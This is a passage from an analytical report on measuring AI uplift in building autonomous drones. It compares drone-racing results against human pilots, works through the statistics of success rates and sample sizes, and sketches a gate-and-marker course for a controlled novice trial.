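The AI Grand Prix rules let teams use generative AI tools to develop their software, but teams must tell the organizers in writing and make sure that this use breaks no licence. The same conditions apply to open-source software. The organizers therefore have a record of which entrants used AI, and a score for each entrant on the same simulated course with the same simulated drone.

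That record would not measure uplift, because teams chose for themselves whether to use the tools. Suppose that AI cuts an experienced builder's time from 20 seconds to 19 and a beginner's from 40 to 32, and that 80 of 100 beginners use it but only 20 of 100 experienced builders do. The AI users then average 29.4 seconds and the others 24, so the users look slower even though the tools helped every builder who used them. If experienced builders used the tools more than beginners did, the comparison would instead exaggerate the benefit.

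A yes-or-no disclosure also treats a team that asked a chatbot to explain an error message the same as one that had an AI model write all its software. If nearly every team discloses some use, few will be left for comparison. Troha's account of the Georgia Tech team covers its methods for perception, state estimation and control but doesn't mention AI coding tools, so an outsider can't tell whether the team used them or how much.

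## Human pilots as the yardstick, in the Swift races and at A2RL

Race times from different years are hard to compare because organizers change the courses and the drones. A human pilot's time on the same course on the same day provides a baseline. If a drone takes 11 seconds and a professional takes 6, the software needs 1.8 times as long, a ratio readers can understand without knowing the course. By this measure, software went from far behind professionals in 2019 to about level with the best of them by 2026. But the ratio also depends on which pilot flew and how each side prepared, and differences in pilots and preparation can be larger than the gap between pilot and software.

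### Eleven seconds against six in 2019

The 11 and 6 seconds come from AlphaPilot's championship race in Austin, Texas. Pressman reports that Delft's drone won the autonomous race in 12 seconds, then flew the course in 11 against Gabriel Kocher, a Drone Racing League professional, who took 6. Beating Kocher would have earned Delft another $250,000. Delft was the best of nine teams chosen from more than 400 applicants, and its drone had crashed out of the season's first race two months earlier. *Human-Piloted Drone Racing* (Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza, 2021) still reported that humans raced drones faster than algorithms did.

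### Swift against three champions

Scaramuzza's group at the University of Zurich overturned that statement a year later. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes 25 races between the group's drone, Swift, and three human champions.

A professional pilot from outside the group designed the course. It had seven square gates in a space of 30 by 30 by 8 metres, and each lap was 75 metres. Two drones took off from a podium at a sound signal, and the first to complete three laps through every gate in order won. A pilot could keep flying after a crash if the drone still worked. If both drones crashed and neither could finish, the one that had gone farther won.

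The pilots were Alex Vanover, the Drone Racing League's 2019 world champion; Thomas Bitmatta, who had twice won the MultiGP International Open World Cup; and Marvin Schaepper, a three-time Swiss champion. Each had a week to practise on the course. Their drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion as Swift, carrying ballast in place of Swift's computer and tracking camera.

Swift won 5 of 9 races against Vanover, 4 of 7 against Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Schaepper. Its total of 15 wins in 25 races is a modest margin over so few races. Swift also flew the fastest race, half a second ahead of the best human time, set by Vanover. At roughly five seconds a lap, that is about 3 percent of a three-lap race. *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) gives best single-lap times of 5.11 seconds for Swift and 5.19 for a pilot, calculated from the Zurich group's released flight recordings.

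Swift was usually fast enough to win. Of its ten losses, it lost four by colliding with the other drone, four by hitting a gate, and two by being slower. Leaving out the four collisions between drones would raise its record to 15 of 21, or 71 percent. But that would overstate Swift's ability, because its software took no account of the other drone, and avoiding an opponent is part of racing. The published breakdown also covers only Swift's losses. If crashes caused most of the pilots' 15 losses, Swift's record would reflect their mistakes as much as its speed.

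A race result is also an imperfect measure of how fast the pilots could fly. A pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash, while Swift flew for the fastest time whether or not it was ahead. The researchers also collected more than 300 time-trial laps from each contestant, and Swift's were faster on average and varied less. The pilots chose on each lap whether to push for speed, so their averages mix cautious laps with fast ones. An assessor who wanted to know a pilot's top speed would have to ask for laps flown at full speed and time them separately.

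### Where the conditions were equal and where they weren't

Matching the drones removed one large source of unfairness, but other differences remained.

| Condition | Swift | Pilots | Side with the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 870 grams, including computer and camera | Same weight, shape and propulsion | Neither |
| Delay between seeing and steering | 40 milliseconds | 220 milliseconds on average, from a study of other pilots | Swift |
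| Sense of motion | Onboard motion sensor | None, because the pilot isn't in the aircraft | Swift |
| Camera | 30 images per second | 120 images per second | Pilots |
| Preparation | Training in simulation, corrected with motion-capture data from the course | A week of practice on the course | Hard to say |
| After a crash | No training in how to recover | Can fly on if the drone still works | Pilots |

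The 220 milliseconds come from Pfeiffer and Scaramuzza, who measured how long steering commands lagged behind eye movements in 21 pilots flying in a racing simulator. All the pilots had at least a year's experience of FPV flying and had entered two or more official races, but they were not champions. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 4.4 metres in 220 milliseconds and 0.8 metres in 40.

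The delay does not put a pilot 3.6 metres behind at every gate, because pilots can prepare for turns on a familiar course. The same study found that they first looked at a gate about 1.5 seconds and 16 metres before reaching it. The delay matters most at the start and when something unexpected happens. Swift left the podium 120 milliseconds before the pilots on average, about a quarter of the half-second gap between its fastest race and the fastest human race. An assessor can exclude the start by timing from the first gate, as A2RL did in 2025.

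Kaufmann and colleagues compare Swift's motion sensor to the human inner ear, but a pilot who isn't on board can't feel the drone move. The pilots, however, get images more often, so a drone at 20 metres per second moves only 17 centimetres between a pilot's images, compared with 67 between Swift's. These figures aren't enough to tell which side had the overall advantage. To find out, the researchers would have had to race Swift again with a different delay or frame rate.

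The motion-capture data are the most disputed item. Swift did not use the hall's tracking cameras while racing, but before the races the group flew it through the full three laps three times, about 50 seconds of flight in total, and compared the cameras' position data with the drone's own estimates. They built the typical errors into the simulator and trained the software further. In the group's simulated tests, three rival methods that lacked such data could not complete a single lap once the simulation included realistic errors or realistic aerodynamics. The 50 seconds of data were therefore a large part of why Swift worked.

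Kaufmann and colleagues liken this preparation to the pilots' week of practice. That is reasonable for comparing a drone with a pilot on that course, since both sides prepared for the exact track they would race on. It is weaker evidence of what builders could do elsewhere, because a pilot needs only the course and some time, while Swift needed a laboratory instrument that few builders have.

The unchanging track probably helped Swift more than it helped the pilots. Michigan Public's *An AI quadcopter has beaten human champions at drone racing* (2023) reports that the software worked only on the course it had trained for. On a new layout, a champion would lose the benefit of the week's practice but could still fly, while Swift would have to be retrained. The basic training took only 50 minutes on one workstation, but Swift's builders would also need new recordings from the course. A fairer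 test of general skill would give both sides a new course and the same few hours to prepare.

### Why changed light or a crash hurt Swift more

Swift corrected its position estimate by finding gate corners in its camera images, which worked reliably only if the gates looked the way they had in training. If sunlight or a different lamp changed their appearance, the software could miss corners, and the errors in its position estimate would grow until the drone hit something. Human pilots recognize a gate in almost any light. Kaufmann and colleagues expect training on more varied conditions to reduce the problem.

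Collisions account for eight of Swift's ten losses, partly because of how the group trained the software. Each simulated flight ended when the drone hit a gate or left the permitted area, so the software got no practice at recovering. Leonard Bauersfeld, one of Swift's builders, told the radio network NPR that even an accidental bump from a rival would make it crash. A champion who clips a gate may lose a second and carry on, as the rules allowed, but Swift usually lost the race after the same contact.

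### Without motion capture, and against other pilots

Bosello and colleagues at the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi tested whether software could match professional pilots without using motion capture. TII also enters a team in A2RL. The researchers held races first in an arena with motion capture and then in a larger hangar without it, where they rebuilt Swift's course as closely as they could. The pilots flew copies of the autonomous drone with lead-filled dummies in place of its computer and camera.

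| | Average lap (seconds) | Best lap (seconds) | Laps | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arena** | | | | |
| Thomas Kund | 7.71 | 6.76 | 49 | 2 |
| Krutharth M. C. | 6.51 | 5.70 | 78 | 7 |
| Minchan Kim | 4.71 | 3.84 | 196 | 5 |
| Drone, own sensors only | 4.65 | 4.40 | 6 | 0 |
| **Hangar** | | | | |
| Minchan Kim | 5.80 | 5.05 | 63 | 2 |
| Drone, own sensors only | 6.02 | 5.92 | 45 | 4 |

In the arena, the drone's average lap was about 1 percent faster than that of Kim, a world champion. That lead depends on one of Kim's 196 laps, which took 15.75 seconds. Without it, Kim's average would be 4.65 seconds, the same as the drone's. The drone's average is based on only six laps, and it started each one with a fresh battery, while Kim flew nearly seven laps per battery. A battery supplies less power as it drains, so the drone had an advantage unrelated to its software.

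In the hangar, Kim was about 4 percent faster than the autonomous drone on average and nearly 0.9 seconds faster on the best lap. The autonomous drone may have lost its lead because it no longer had motion capture, but the course, the lighting and the number of laps per battery changed too. It was far more consistent than Kim, with a standard deviation of 0.06 seconds against his 0.40. Three of its four crashes were collisions with Kim's drone, and Kim recovered from two of them.

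The choice of pilot mattered much more than the choice of hall. Kund and Krutharth both ranked in the top ten of the Drone Champions League, yet in the arena their average laps were about 64 and 38 percent longer than Kim's. The drone therefore took 40 percent less time than Kund, 29 percent less than Krutharth, and almost exactly as long as Kim. A builder could truthfully report any of these figures as a comparison with a professional.

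### The 2025 knockout at A2RL

At A2RL's April 2025 event, human pilots raced autonomous drones in a contest that none of the builders had organized. The best-ranked pilots from a separate human competition in the same hall faced the best-ranked drones in a three-round knockout. TU Delft stresses the difference from Zurich's Swift races, where the researchers controlled the hardware and conditions. Swift also had a stereo camera, while A2RL's drones had a single lens.

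Delft's drone won the knockout. Bahnam and colleagues give the organizers' times, which include these five heats between a pilot and a drone.

| Round | Drone | Drone's time (seconds) | Pilot | Pilot's time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | Delft | 17.18 | Vicent | None |
| Quarter-final | KAIST | None | Killian | 24.07 |
| Quarter-final | Fly for Future | None | Yuki | 23.06 |
| Semi-final | Delft | 16.59 | Killian | None |
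| Final | Delft | None | Yuki | None |

At least one side failed to finish in each of these heats, so no heat gives two times to compare. In each of the first four, the only side to complete the course won. Neither side has a time in the final, and Bahnam and colleagues count it as Delft's win without explaining how the organizers decided it. If the organizers used a rule like Zurich's, the drone that got farther would have won.

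Times from other heats are better evidence of Delft's speed than its wins. The two beaten semi-finalists, both human, finished in 19.14 and 19.71 seconds when they raced each other. Delft's 16.59 is about 13 percent faster than the better of those. The comparison is still uncertain because the pilots' times changed with their opponents. Killian took 24.07 seconds against a drone that failed to finish and 19.71 against another person, and Yuki's times likewise fell from 23.06 to 20.74. Both may have slowed down once the drone was out. A time trial for the pilots, under the same rules as the drones' 15-minute trial, would have given a cleaner baseline.

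A knockout also leaves much to chance when the contestants often crash. M17, the controller Delft used in the quarter-final, completed five of its seven flights at the competition. At that rate, a drone would finish three heats in a row only 36 percent of the time. A slower but very reliable pilot would have had a good chance of beating it at some point.

### The 2026 final

In January 2026, the human pilot, Kim, beat TII Racing 5–4 in a best-of-nine final. TII Racing is the team from the institute that had earlier tested its drones against Kim. They were tied at four wins each when the drone hit a gate in the last heat. Nine heats are better evidence than a single knockout race, but 5–4 is the closest possible result in a best-of-nine.

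Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, an account on TII's own site, writes that Kim often let the drone take an early lead and then flew clean laps until the drone crashed. In the last heat, Dajani writes, Kim stayed back from the drone to avoid the air its propellers had disturbed, but according to the organizers' press release, published by ITWeb, Kim was already leading when the drone hit the gate. The difference matters for judging whether the drone lost because it was too slow or because it crashed while ahead.

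Aaesha Al Shehhi, a senior researcher on the TII team, said the main difference between the human pilot and the drone was the ability to recover. Kim had crashed and carried on, which the drone could not do. Al Shehhi also mentioned unfamiliar lighting and disturbance from nearby drones. These are the weaknesses that Swift's builders had listed three years earlier, although TII had trained its software with simulated disturbances.

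The organizers called the contest a like-for-like comparison because the autonomous drones had only one camera and a motion sensor. The match was closer to equal than the one in Zurich, but the motion sensor still measures accelerations that a pilot can't feel. The autonomous drones, however, couldn't recover from a crash. Nerves affected only the human side, and Kim said after the race that it had been hard to breathe while flying.

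The drone, the human opponent and the format all changed between Delft's win in 2025 and TII's loss in 2026, so the loss does not mean that software got worse. Kim was not one of the three pilots Delft's drone beat, and had been far faster than two other professionals in TII's arena. To track progress from year to year, the organizers could invite the same few pilots to each event and publish their times on a clear course.

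### What "champion-level" leaves out

The "champion-level" claim is narrow and well supported. On one indoor course that both sides had practised, with matched drones, Swift beat each of three champions several times and flew the fastest race. The University of Zurich's *AI Drone beats Human World Champions* makes the broader claim that this was the first time an AI had beaten a human champion in a real physical sport. Delft claims to be the first to beat human pilots at an international drone racing competition. Both claims can be true because Delft's is about an independent contest.

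Neither claim covers flight in general. Guido de Croon, of the Delft team, wrote in a commentary on the Swift paper that a drone able to beat humans in any racing environment would have to cope with wind, changing light, other drones and gates that are harder to see. Delft's drone met only some of these requirements two years later. It had no avoidance software and depended on the gates being rectangular, whereas Bahnam and colleagues note that human pilots adapt to new gate shapes without training.

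The phrase also leaves out reliability. Swift lost 8 of its 25 races, nearly a third, after hitting a gate or another drone. A pilot could lose that many races to collisions and still be champion, because racing rewards wins.

### Why a champion is the wrong baseline for a novice builder

All the builders in these races were experts. Al Shehhi called TII's team, at about two and a half years old, still very young compared with rivals that had been in the field for more than a decade. AlphaPilot's best team, chosen from hundreds of applicants, took nearly twice as long as Kocher. A beginner with a few weeks to write flight software, with or without an AI model, has almost no chance of beating a champion, so a test that counted only wins over champions would probably score every beginner at zero.

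In an uplift assessment, the baseline that matters is the group without the AI model. Suppose that beginners without the model build drones that finish a course in 60 seconds on average, beginners with it build drones that average 30 seconds, and a champion pilot takes 6. Both groups lose every race to the champion, so the measured uplift in wins is zero, even though the AI model halved the time. Dividing each drone's time by the champion's shows the difference, with average scores of 10 and 5. But the champion's time adds nothing to the comparison between the groups, because the second group is twice as fast as the first whichever pilot's time the assessor divides by.

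Pilots are still useful for checking that a course can be flown, as in FLA. A champion is a poor choice for this too, because they may get through gates too tight for nearly everyone else. A few ordinary pilots would be cheaper and more informative. An assessor should report all their times, because even the three professionals in TII's arena had average lap times from 4.71 to 7.71 seconds.

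## How many flights a result needs

Swift won 15 of its 25 races against the three champions, or 60 percent. If every race had been a coin toss, Swift would still have won 15 or more about 21 percent of the time. Every success rate and race time in these programs has this kind of uncertainty. The number of flights behind a published figure ranges from three to several hundred, and larger counts aren't always stronger evidence.

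### The range of rates that fits a count

An observed success rate is an estimate of the true rate, meaning the share of runs a drone would complete over an endless series under the same conditions. A confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the observed count reasonably well. The statistician Edwin Wilson proposed a version in 1927 that works for small samples and extreme rates:

interval = [*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

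Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. Across many tests, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true rate. For Swift, *p* is 0.6 and *n* is 25, so the interval is 0.587 ± 0.179, or 41 to 77 percent.

The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives an interval of zero width when every run succeeds. For three successes in three runs, the interval is 100 to 100 percent, although three flights can't prove the drone perfect. Wilson's formula gives 44 to 100 percent. *Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers several such intervals for people who test instruments.

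| Result | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift, races won | 15 of 25 | 60% | 41–77% |
| Delft's controller M23, flights completed | 38 of 43 | 88% | 76–95% |
| Delft's controller M17, flights completed | 5 of 7 | 71% | 36–92% |
| FLA Experiment 4, reached the goal | 49 of 303 | 16% | 12–21% |
| FLA Experiment 4, returned to start | 23 of 303 | 8% | 5–11% |

Swift's interval includes 50 percent, so its record doesn't show that it would beat these pilots in most races. If it had won 60 of 100 races, the same rate, the interval would start just above 50 percent. Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many runs. Measuring a rate near 50 percent to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 runs, and measuring it to within 5 points takes about 384.

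The M17 flights also show how little a small comparison can prove. The drone's motion sensor went off the scale in hard turns, so the Delft team wrote a correction. Bahnam and colleagues report a 50 percent success rate without the correction (two of four flights) and 100 percent with it (three of three). But even if the correction had done nothing, there would have been a 29 percent chance that both crashes fell among the four uncorrected flights. The team's better evidence comes from replaying the recording of a crash, where the corrected software followed the drone's path into the gate after the uncorrected software had lost track of it.

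### Why 303 runs can be worth 50

Wilson's formula assumes that every run has the same chance of success and that one run's result gives no information about another's. FLA's runs break both assumptions because only three teams flew them. Suppose two teams fly ten runs each, and one always succeeds and the other always fails. The pooled success rate over the 20 runs is 50 percent, and the formula gives an interval of 30 to 70 percent. But those runs come from only two teams, and a third team's success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

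Statisticians call such groups of similar runs clusters and measure the similarity with a number called the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs by the same team are no more alike than runs by different teams, and 1 if all of a team's runs end the same way. If every team flies *m* runs, the uncertainty grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent runs. In FLA's Experiment 4, the three teams averaged 101 runs each. Even with a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 6, so the 303 runs are as informative as about 50 independent runs. The interval for returning to the start then widens from 5–11 percent to about 3–18 percent. The true ρ could be much higher, and nobody can calculate it from the pooled totals that Norton and Yanco report.

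Differences between the teams matter for estimating what a typical builder would achieve, but not for estimating how often those three teams would succeed again on those tasks. Likewise, Experiment 2 used seven task designs, so its 136 runs provide a good deal of evidence about those seven and much less about outdoor courses in general.

Laps within a single flight are also clustered. If a drone flies six laps on one battery, a badly adjusted camera will affect all six. Bahnam and colleagues' 43 flights with M23 came from one builder at one event, so the interval of 76 to 95 percent applies only to that controller in that hall.

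### A worked sample size

Comparing two rates takes more flights than measuring one. FLA's success rate rose from 29 percent in Experiment 2 to 36 percent in Experiment 3, over 389 runs in total. Even if the runs were independent, the 95 percent interval for the change would run from a fall of about 2 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

An uplift assessment compares two groups of builders, so its planners need to know in advance how many flights would reveal a given difference. Suppose that teams without an AI model succeed in 16 percent of runs, the rate at which FLA's teams reached the goal in Experiment 4, and that the model doubles this to 32 percent. A standard formula gives the number of independent flights for each group:

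*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent of studies in which the model has no effect. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real effect, at 80 percent. The two rates give 7.84 × (0.134 + 0.218) ÷ 0.0256, or about 108 flights per group.

The 108 flights per group would have to come from 108 different teams. If each team flies ten times and the correlation between flights by the same team (ρ) is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7. Each group then needs about 400 flights by 40 teams. FLA's testers recorded 812 runs in Phase 1, slightly more than the 800 this design needs in total, but from 3 teams instead of 80.

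The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The true rates are 16 and 32 percent. FLA's 16 percent came from expert teams on a hard course, and beginners could score far lower or higher on a different one.
- Chance decides which teams get the model, and teams don't share code or advice.
- Every team flies exactly ten scored runs on the same set of courses, and no team drops out.
- ρ is 0.3 in both groups. None of the programs published a value, so this is a guess. At an average rate of 16 percent, it means that the true rates of individual teams have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, with many teams near zero and a few above 40 percent.
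- The test is two-sided, so it would also detect harm from the model, and the assessors have chosen it before seeing any results.
- The bell curve is a good enough approximation to the spread of results. It gets worse as the number of teams falls, so a small study should add a few teams to what the formula gives.

The number of teams needed depends heavily on ρ. With ten flights per team, each group needs 21 teams if ρ is 0.1 and 60 if it is 0.5. The size of the effect matters even more. Detecting a rise from 16 to 24 percent takes about 144 teams per group, while detecting a rise from 16 to 48 percent takes about 11. A contest with 14 teams, like the 2025 A2RL finals, could split them into two groups of seven. With ten flights per team and a ρ of 0.3, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise only if the rate went from 16 to at least about 56 percent.

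Adding flights per team helps less than planners might expect. The following figures are for the original example, a rise from 16 to 32 percent with ρ = 0.3.

| Flights per team | Teams per group | Flights per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 108 |
| 5 | 48 | 240 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 |
| 20 | 37 | 740 |
| 100 | 34 | 3,400 |

Each group needs at least 33 teams, however many flights each team makes. Going from one flight per team to five reduces the number of teams needed per group by 60, but going from 20 to 100 reduces it by only three. Five to ten flights per team is therefore a sensible range, unless extra flights cost almost nothing.

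The analysis also has to account for the clustering of flights by team. The simplest way is to calculate each team's success rate and compare the two groups' averages, each based on 40 rates. Treating the 400 flights in each group as independent would make the interval about half as wide as it should be and would often lead to false findings of an effect.

### Extra attempts make the best time faster

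The fastest-time rule in A2RL's time trial favoured teams that fitted in more attempts. For example, a drone with a 5 percent chance of beating 17 seconds on each run has a 23 percent chance of doing so at least once in 5 runs and a 64 percent chance in 20.

If times follow a bell curve, the best of 2 runs is on average 0.56 standard deviations faster than the average run. The best of 5 is 1.16 faster, the best of 20 is 1.87, and the best of 100 is 2.51. The first few attempts therefore improve the best time most, and the difference between 300 and 500 attempts matters little.

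In Swift's time trials, Kaufmann and colleagues compare best single laps drawn from large but unequal numbers of attempts: 483 by Swift, 331 by Vanover, 469 by Bitmatta and 345 by Schaepper. If lap times follow a bell curve, Swift's 152 extra laps over Vanover improve its expected best by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The paper also compares the best average over three consecutive laps. Swift had the fewest attempts at this, 115 against Bitmatta's 338, so the bias favoured Bitmatta by about a third of a standard deviation.

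An uplift assessment would have few flights, so comparing teams' best times would introduce a large bias. Suppose that two groups write equally good software, but the group with the AI model repairs its drones faster and so flies 20 scored runs per team while the other group flies 5. The first group's best times will be about 0.7 standard deviations faster. If a beginner's run times have a standard deviation of 3 seconds, that is an advantage of about 2 seconds. Repairing a drone quickly may be a real benefit of the model, but it should be measured separately, for example by the time a team takes to get ready for its next flight.

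Reliability has a similar effect. A team that finishes five of six runs has more times to choose from than a team that finishes two. An assessor who still wants a best time can take each team's fastest time from its first five attempts, counting unfinished attempts toward the five. Comparing the best builder in each group raises the same problem, because the larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional.

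### Times for runs that didn't finish

A median over all attempts, with unfinished runs ranked last, avoids much of this. The assessor has to treat a crash as worse than any finish, but doesn't have to assign it a time. Suppose a drone finishes six of nine runs, in 20, 21, 22, 23, 24 and 25 seconds. The median of the finished runs is 22.5 seconds, but the median of all nine is the fifth fastest, 24 seconds.

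The 2025 A2RL knockout shows how much this can change a comparison. Bahnam and colleagues print the organizers' times for seven heats, including two in which pilots raced each other. Half of the 14 entries in those heats have no time.

| | Entries | Finished | Median of finished runs | Median with unfinished runs last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous drones | 5 | 2 | 16.9 s | None |
| Pilots | 9 | 5 | 20.7 s | 24.1 s |

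Among finished runs, the drones were almost 4 seconds faster. Over all entries, only the pilots have a median time, because most of the drone entries have no time. We can't tell from either comparison which side was better, because three of the five drone entries were Delft's and the intervals for the finishing rates overlap widely, at 12 to 77 percent for the drones and 27 to 81 percent for the pilots.

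If fewer than half the runs finish, the assessor can report "no median" together with the time by which a quarter of all runs had finished. This may often happen with beginners' drones. The assessor also needs a time limit, so that a drone hovering in front of a gate eventually counts as unfinished.

The median is a poor measure of reliability. Two drones could both have a median time of 24 seconds while one finishes 55 percent of its runs and the other 95 percent, so the assessor should report the success rate first, as a count out of all attempts, and then the median. To compare groups, the assessor can rank all the teams by their medians, with teams that have no median tied for last, and test whether one group tends to rank higher.

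### Repeated trials in the NIST, ASTM and DECISIVE tests

Engineers who write standard robot tests have already turned some of these statistics into simple rules. NIST develops tests for emergency-response robots, and the standards body ASTM International publishes them. One score sheet in NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2021), for ground robots driving along a line, allows a claim of 80 percent reliability with 80 percent confidence after at least 10 repetitions with no faults, 20 with one fault or 30 with three.

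A robot that succeeds exactly 80 percent of the time has an 11 percent chance (0.8¹⁰) of completing ten repetitions in a row, and a worse robot has a smaller chance. Ten successes in a row are therefore good evidence that a robot succeeds at least 80 percent of the time. The rule is stricter than it needs to be, since eight in a row would meet the 80 percent confidence level. With one fault, the minimum is 14 repetitions, and with three it is 27.

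On this sheet, a faulted repetition scores zero but still counts as an attempt. The clock keeps running, and the average speed is the distance covered in successful repetitions divided by total elapsed time. A robot that attempts ten 60-metre laps in ten minutes and completes eight averages 48 metres per minute, not 60. FLA's speed metric would have excluded the two failed laps.

Such a rule works only if the tester counts every attempt. NIST, in its general guidance for robot tests, describes a metric of ten continuous repetitions and says that testers catalogue all the failures that interrupt them. Without that record, a team could keep trying until it got ten successes in a row. A robot that succeeds 80 percent of the time would need about 42 attempts on average to do this, and one that succeeds 70 percent of the time would need about 115.

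NIST's tests for small drones award points rather than a pass or fail. In NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2021), a remote pilot flies past a row of stands holding buckets and points the camera into each bucket. A picture that shows the whole ring printed inside earns 5 points, and a partial ring earns 1. The pilot does this 20 times in a trial, for up to 100 points, and the organizations that use the test choose their own pass mark.

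Partial credit makes a score more informative than a single pass or fail, but the 20 alignments come from one pilot on one flight. With a ρ of 0.3, they would be worth about three independent ones. NIST (2021) describes a training course that repeats tests at least partly for this reason. Students take part in three trials of each test to practise the roles of pilot, observer and proctor, and average scores from timed trials on the last day help to set proficiency standards.

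NIST's test lanes are cheap to build, and every organization can build the same ones, so scores from different years and places are comparable. FLA's testers, by contrast, changed the courses from one experiment to the next. According to NIST's *Emergency Response Robots Project Report* (2021), more than 120 people tried 20 of the test methods at one event in Georgia. But a NIST score combines the pilot's skill with the drone's quality, so an assessor of autonomous flight could borrow the lanes but would have to collect new baseline scores.

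Norton and Yanco's research centre later wrote tests for drones indoors and underground, in a US Army project called DECISIVE. The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues, 2022) specifies five trials in the tests of path accuracy and obstacle avoidance. For flights through doorways, windows and manholes, the tester picks a number of successes and flies until the drone reaches it. Ten successes without a failure support a claim of 85 percent reliability with 80 percent confidence, and five support a claim of 70 percent at the same confidence. This matches the calculation above, since 0.85¹⁰ is 0.20 and 0.7⁵ is 0.17.

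The handbook's third example gives 75 percent reliability with 85 percent confidence for ten successes and one failure, but the same calculation gives a confidence of about 80 percent. For the underlying statistics, the handbook cites a NIST note, *Confirming a Performance Threshold with a Binary Experimental Response* (Leber, Pibida and Enders, 2019). By the same method, the three successes that FLA required on each warehouse task would support a claim of only about 58 percent reliability with 80 percent confidence, even if there were no failures between them.

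The handbook also separates contact from failure. A drone may touch a doorway frame and still pass if it flies on without help, and the tester logs the collision separately. In the handbook's anonymous example, one drone passed all ten trials but hit something in five of them. In the obstacle tests, testers record a collision as zero distance from the obstacle and include it in the average, so a failure lowers the score there too.

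Five trials can't separate similar drones, though. In the handbook's example of obstacle tests, one drone collides in two flights out of five and another in one, and the intervals for those rates are 12–77 percent and 4–62 percent. The project spread its tests over many drones and methods instead. According to the *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report*, the first phase had over 230 tests of 8 drones with 20 methods, or one to two tests per drone and method. The *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (Norton, Donoghue and Gavriel, 2025) reports about the same ratio for the second phase, with over 100 tests of 8 drones with 9 methods. The first-phase report also named the best in class for each method, but if eight drones all had a true success rate of 80 percent and flew five trials each, two or three of them would typically score 100 percent by luck.

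These pass rules suit a fire department that wants to know whether a drone is reliable enough to buy, but they suit an uplift assessment less well, because beginners' drones will probably fall far below the threshold with or without an AI model. A drone that succeeds in 32 percent of its runs would complete ten in a row about once in 90,000 tries. Under a clean-ten rule, both groups in the worked example would almost certainly score zero, even though the model doubled the success rate.

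## What an AI uplift assessment could borrow and what it must add

Beginners will almost never fly ten clean runs in a row, so an uplift assessment needs easier steps on the way to a full flight. The drone programs supply most of what it needs. An assessor could ask beginners to write software that flies a small drone through gates in a netted hall, reads printed markers and returns the drone to its starting point. These tasks use sensing, state estimation, planning and control, and they involve no weapon. No contest compared builders who had an AI model with builders who didn't, so the design of that comparison has to come from trials in other fields.

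### A course of gates and markers

The assessor could score five steps, each harder than the one before.

| Step | Task | How the referee checks it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Get live camera and motion data onto the builder's computer | Moves the drone by hand and watches the data change | Project Fetch |
| 2 | Take off, hover for 30 seconds and land | Landing inside a marked circle | None; contests took it for granted |
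| 3 | Fly through one gate | Cameras on the gate | First virtual round of the AI Grand Prix |
| 4 | Fly through four gates to a far platform | Three cameras around the platform | FLA, reaching the goal |
| 5 | Return to the start | Three cameras around the start | FLA, returning |

Every builder would get the same assembled drone with one camera, one motion sensor and guards around the propellers. Giving everyone the same sensors follows the practice of the races rather than FLA. The guards would save practice time, since beginners crash often and repairing drones has little to do with writing flight software.

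Builders also need equal information. Norton and Yanco describe how FLA's testers gave every team the same mission file. An assessor could likewise give every builder a file with the direction and distance to the far platform, the size of the gates and pictures of the platform. The file should leave out the exact positions of the gates, because a builder who had them could program a fixed route, and step 3 would test little more than hovering. Entrants in the AI Grand Prix get rough positions at most and have to find the gates by camera.

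The assessor could set a deadline for every builder to hand in the software and stop changing it. Staff would then fly each builder's software once on each of ten layouts that nobody outside the organizing team has seen. SubT's Virtual Competition worked in a similar way, and the assessor would not need the isolation rules of SubT's physical final. Both groups should fly the same ten layouts, so that neither gets an easier set.

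Unlike FLA's courses, the steps should stay the same from one assessment to the next. Including both easy and hard steps each time still gives a scale of increasing difficulty. Scoring steps 4 and 5 separately keeps FLA's two-stage measure of success.

Eight markers along the route could provide partial credit within a flight. The drone's software could send up to nine reports, each giving a marker's number and position, and would earn a point for each position within half a metre of the correct one. The limit on reports, as tight as SubT's, would discourage guessing. Because each marker has its number printed on it, the points would mostly measure how far the drone got and whether it tracked its own position accurately.

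DARPA gave SubT's chief judge the final say on scoring, and the AI Grand Prix gives it to the race organizer. An uplift assessment needs to take more care over the referee's independence. The referee also shouldn't know which builders had the model, because a referee who expects AI to help may favor those builders on close calls. This is easier to arrange for drones than for most trials, because staff can load each builder's software under a code number so that the referee sees only a drone in flight.

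### The comparison that contests lack

The best public example of the missing comparison comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks, 77 with AI models and the internet and 76 with the internet alone. An independent statistician assigned participants to the groups using a public source of random numbers, so others can audit the assignment. Assessors scored the samples under code names and in mixed batches, so they couldn't tell which group a sample came from.

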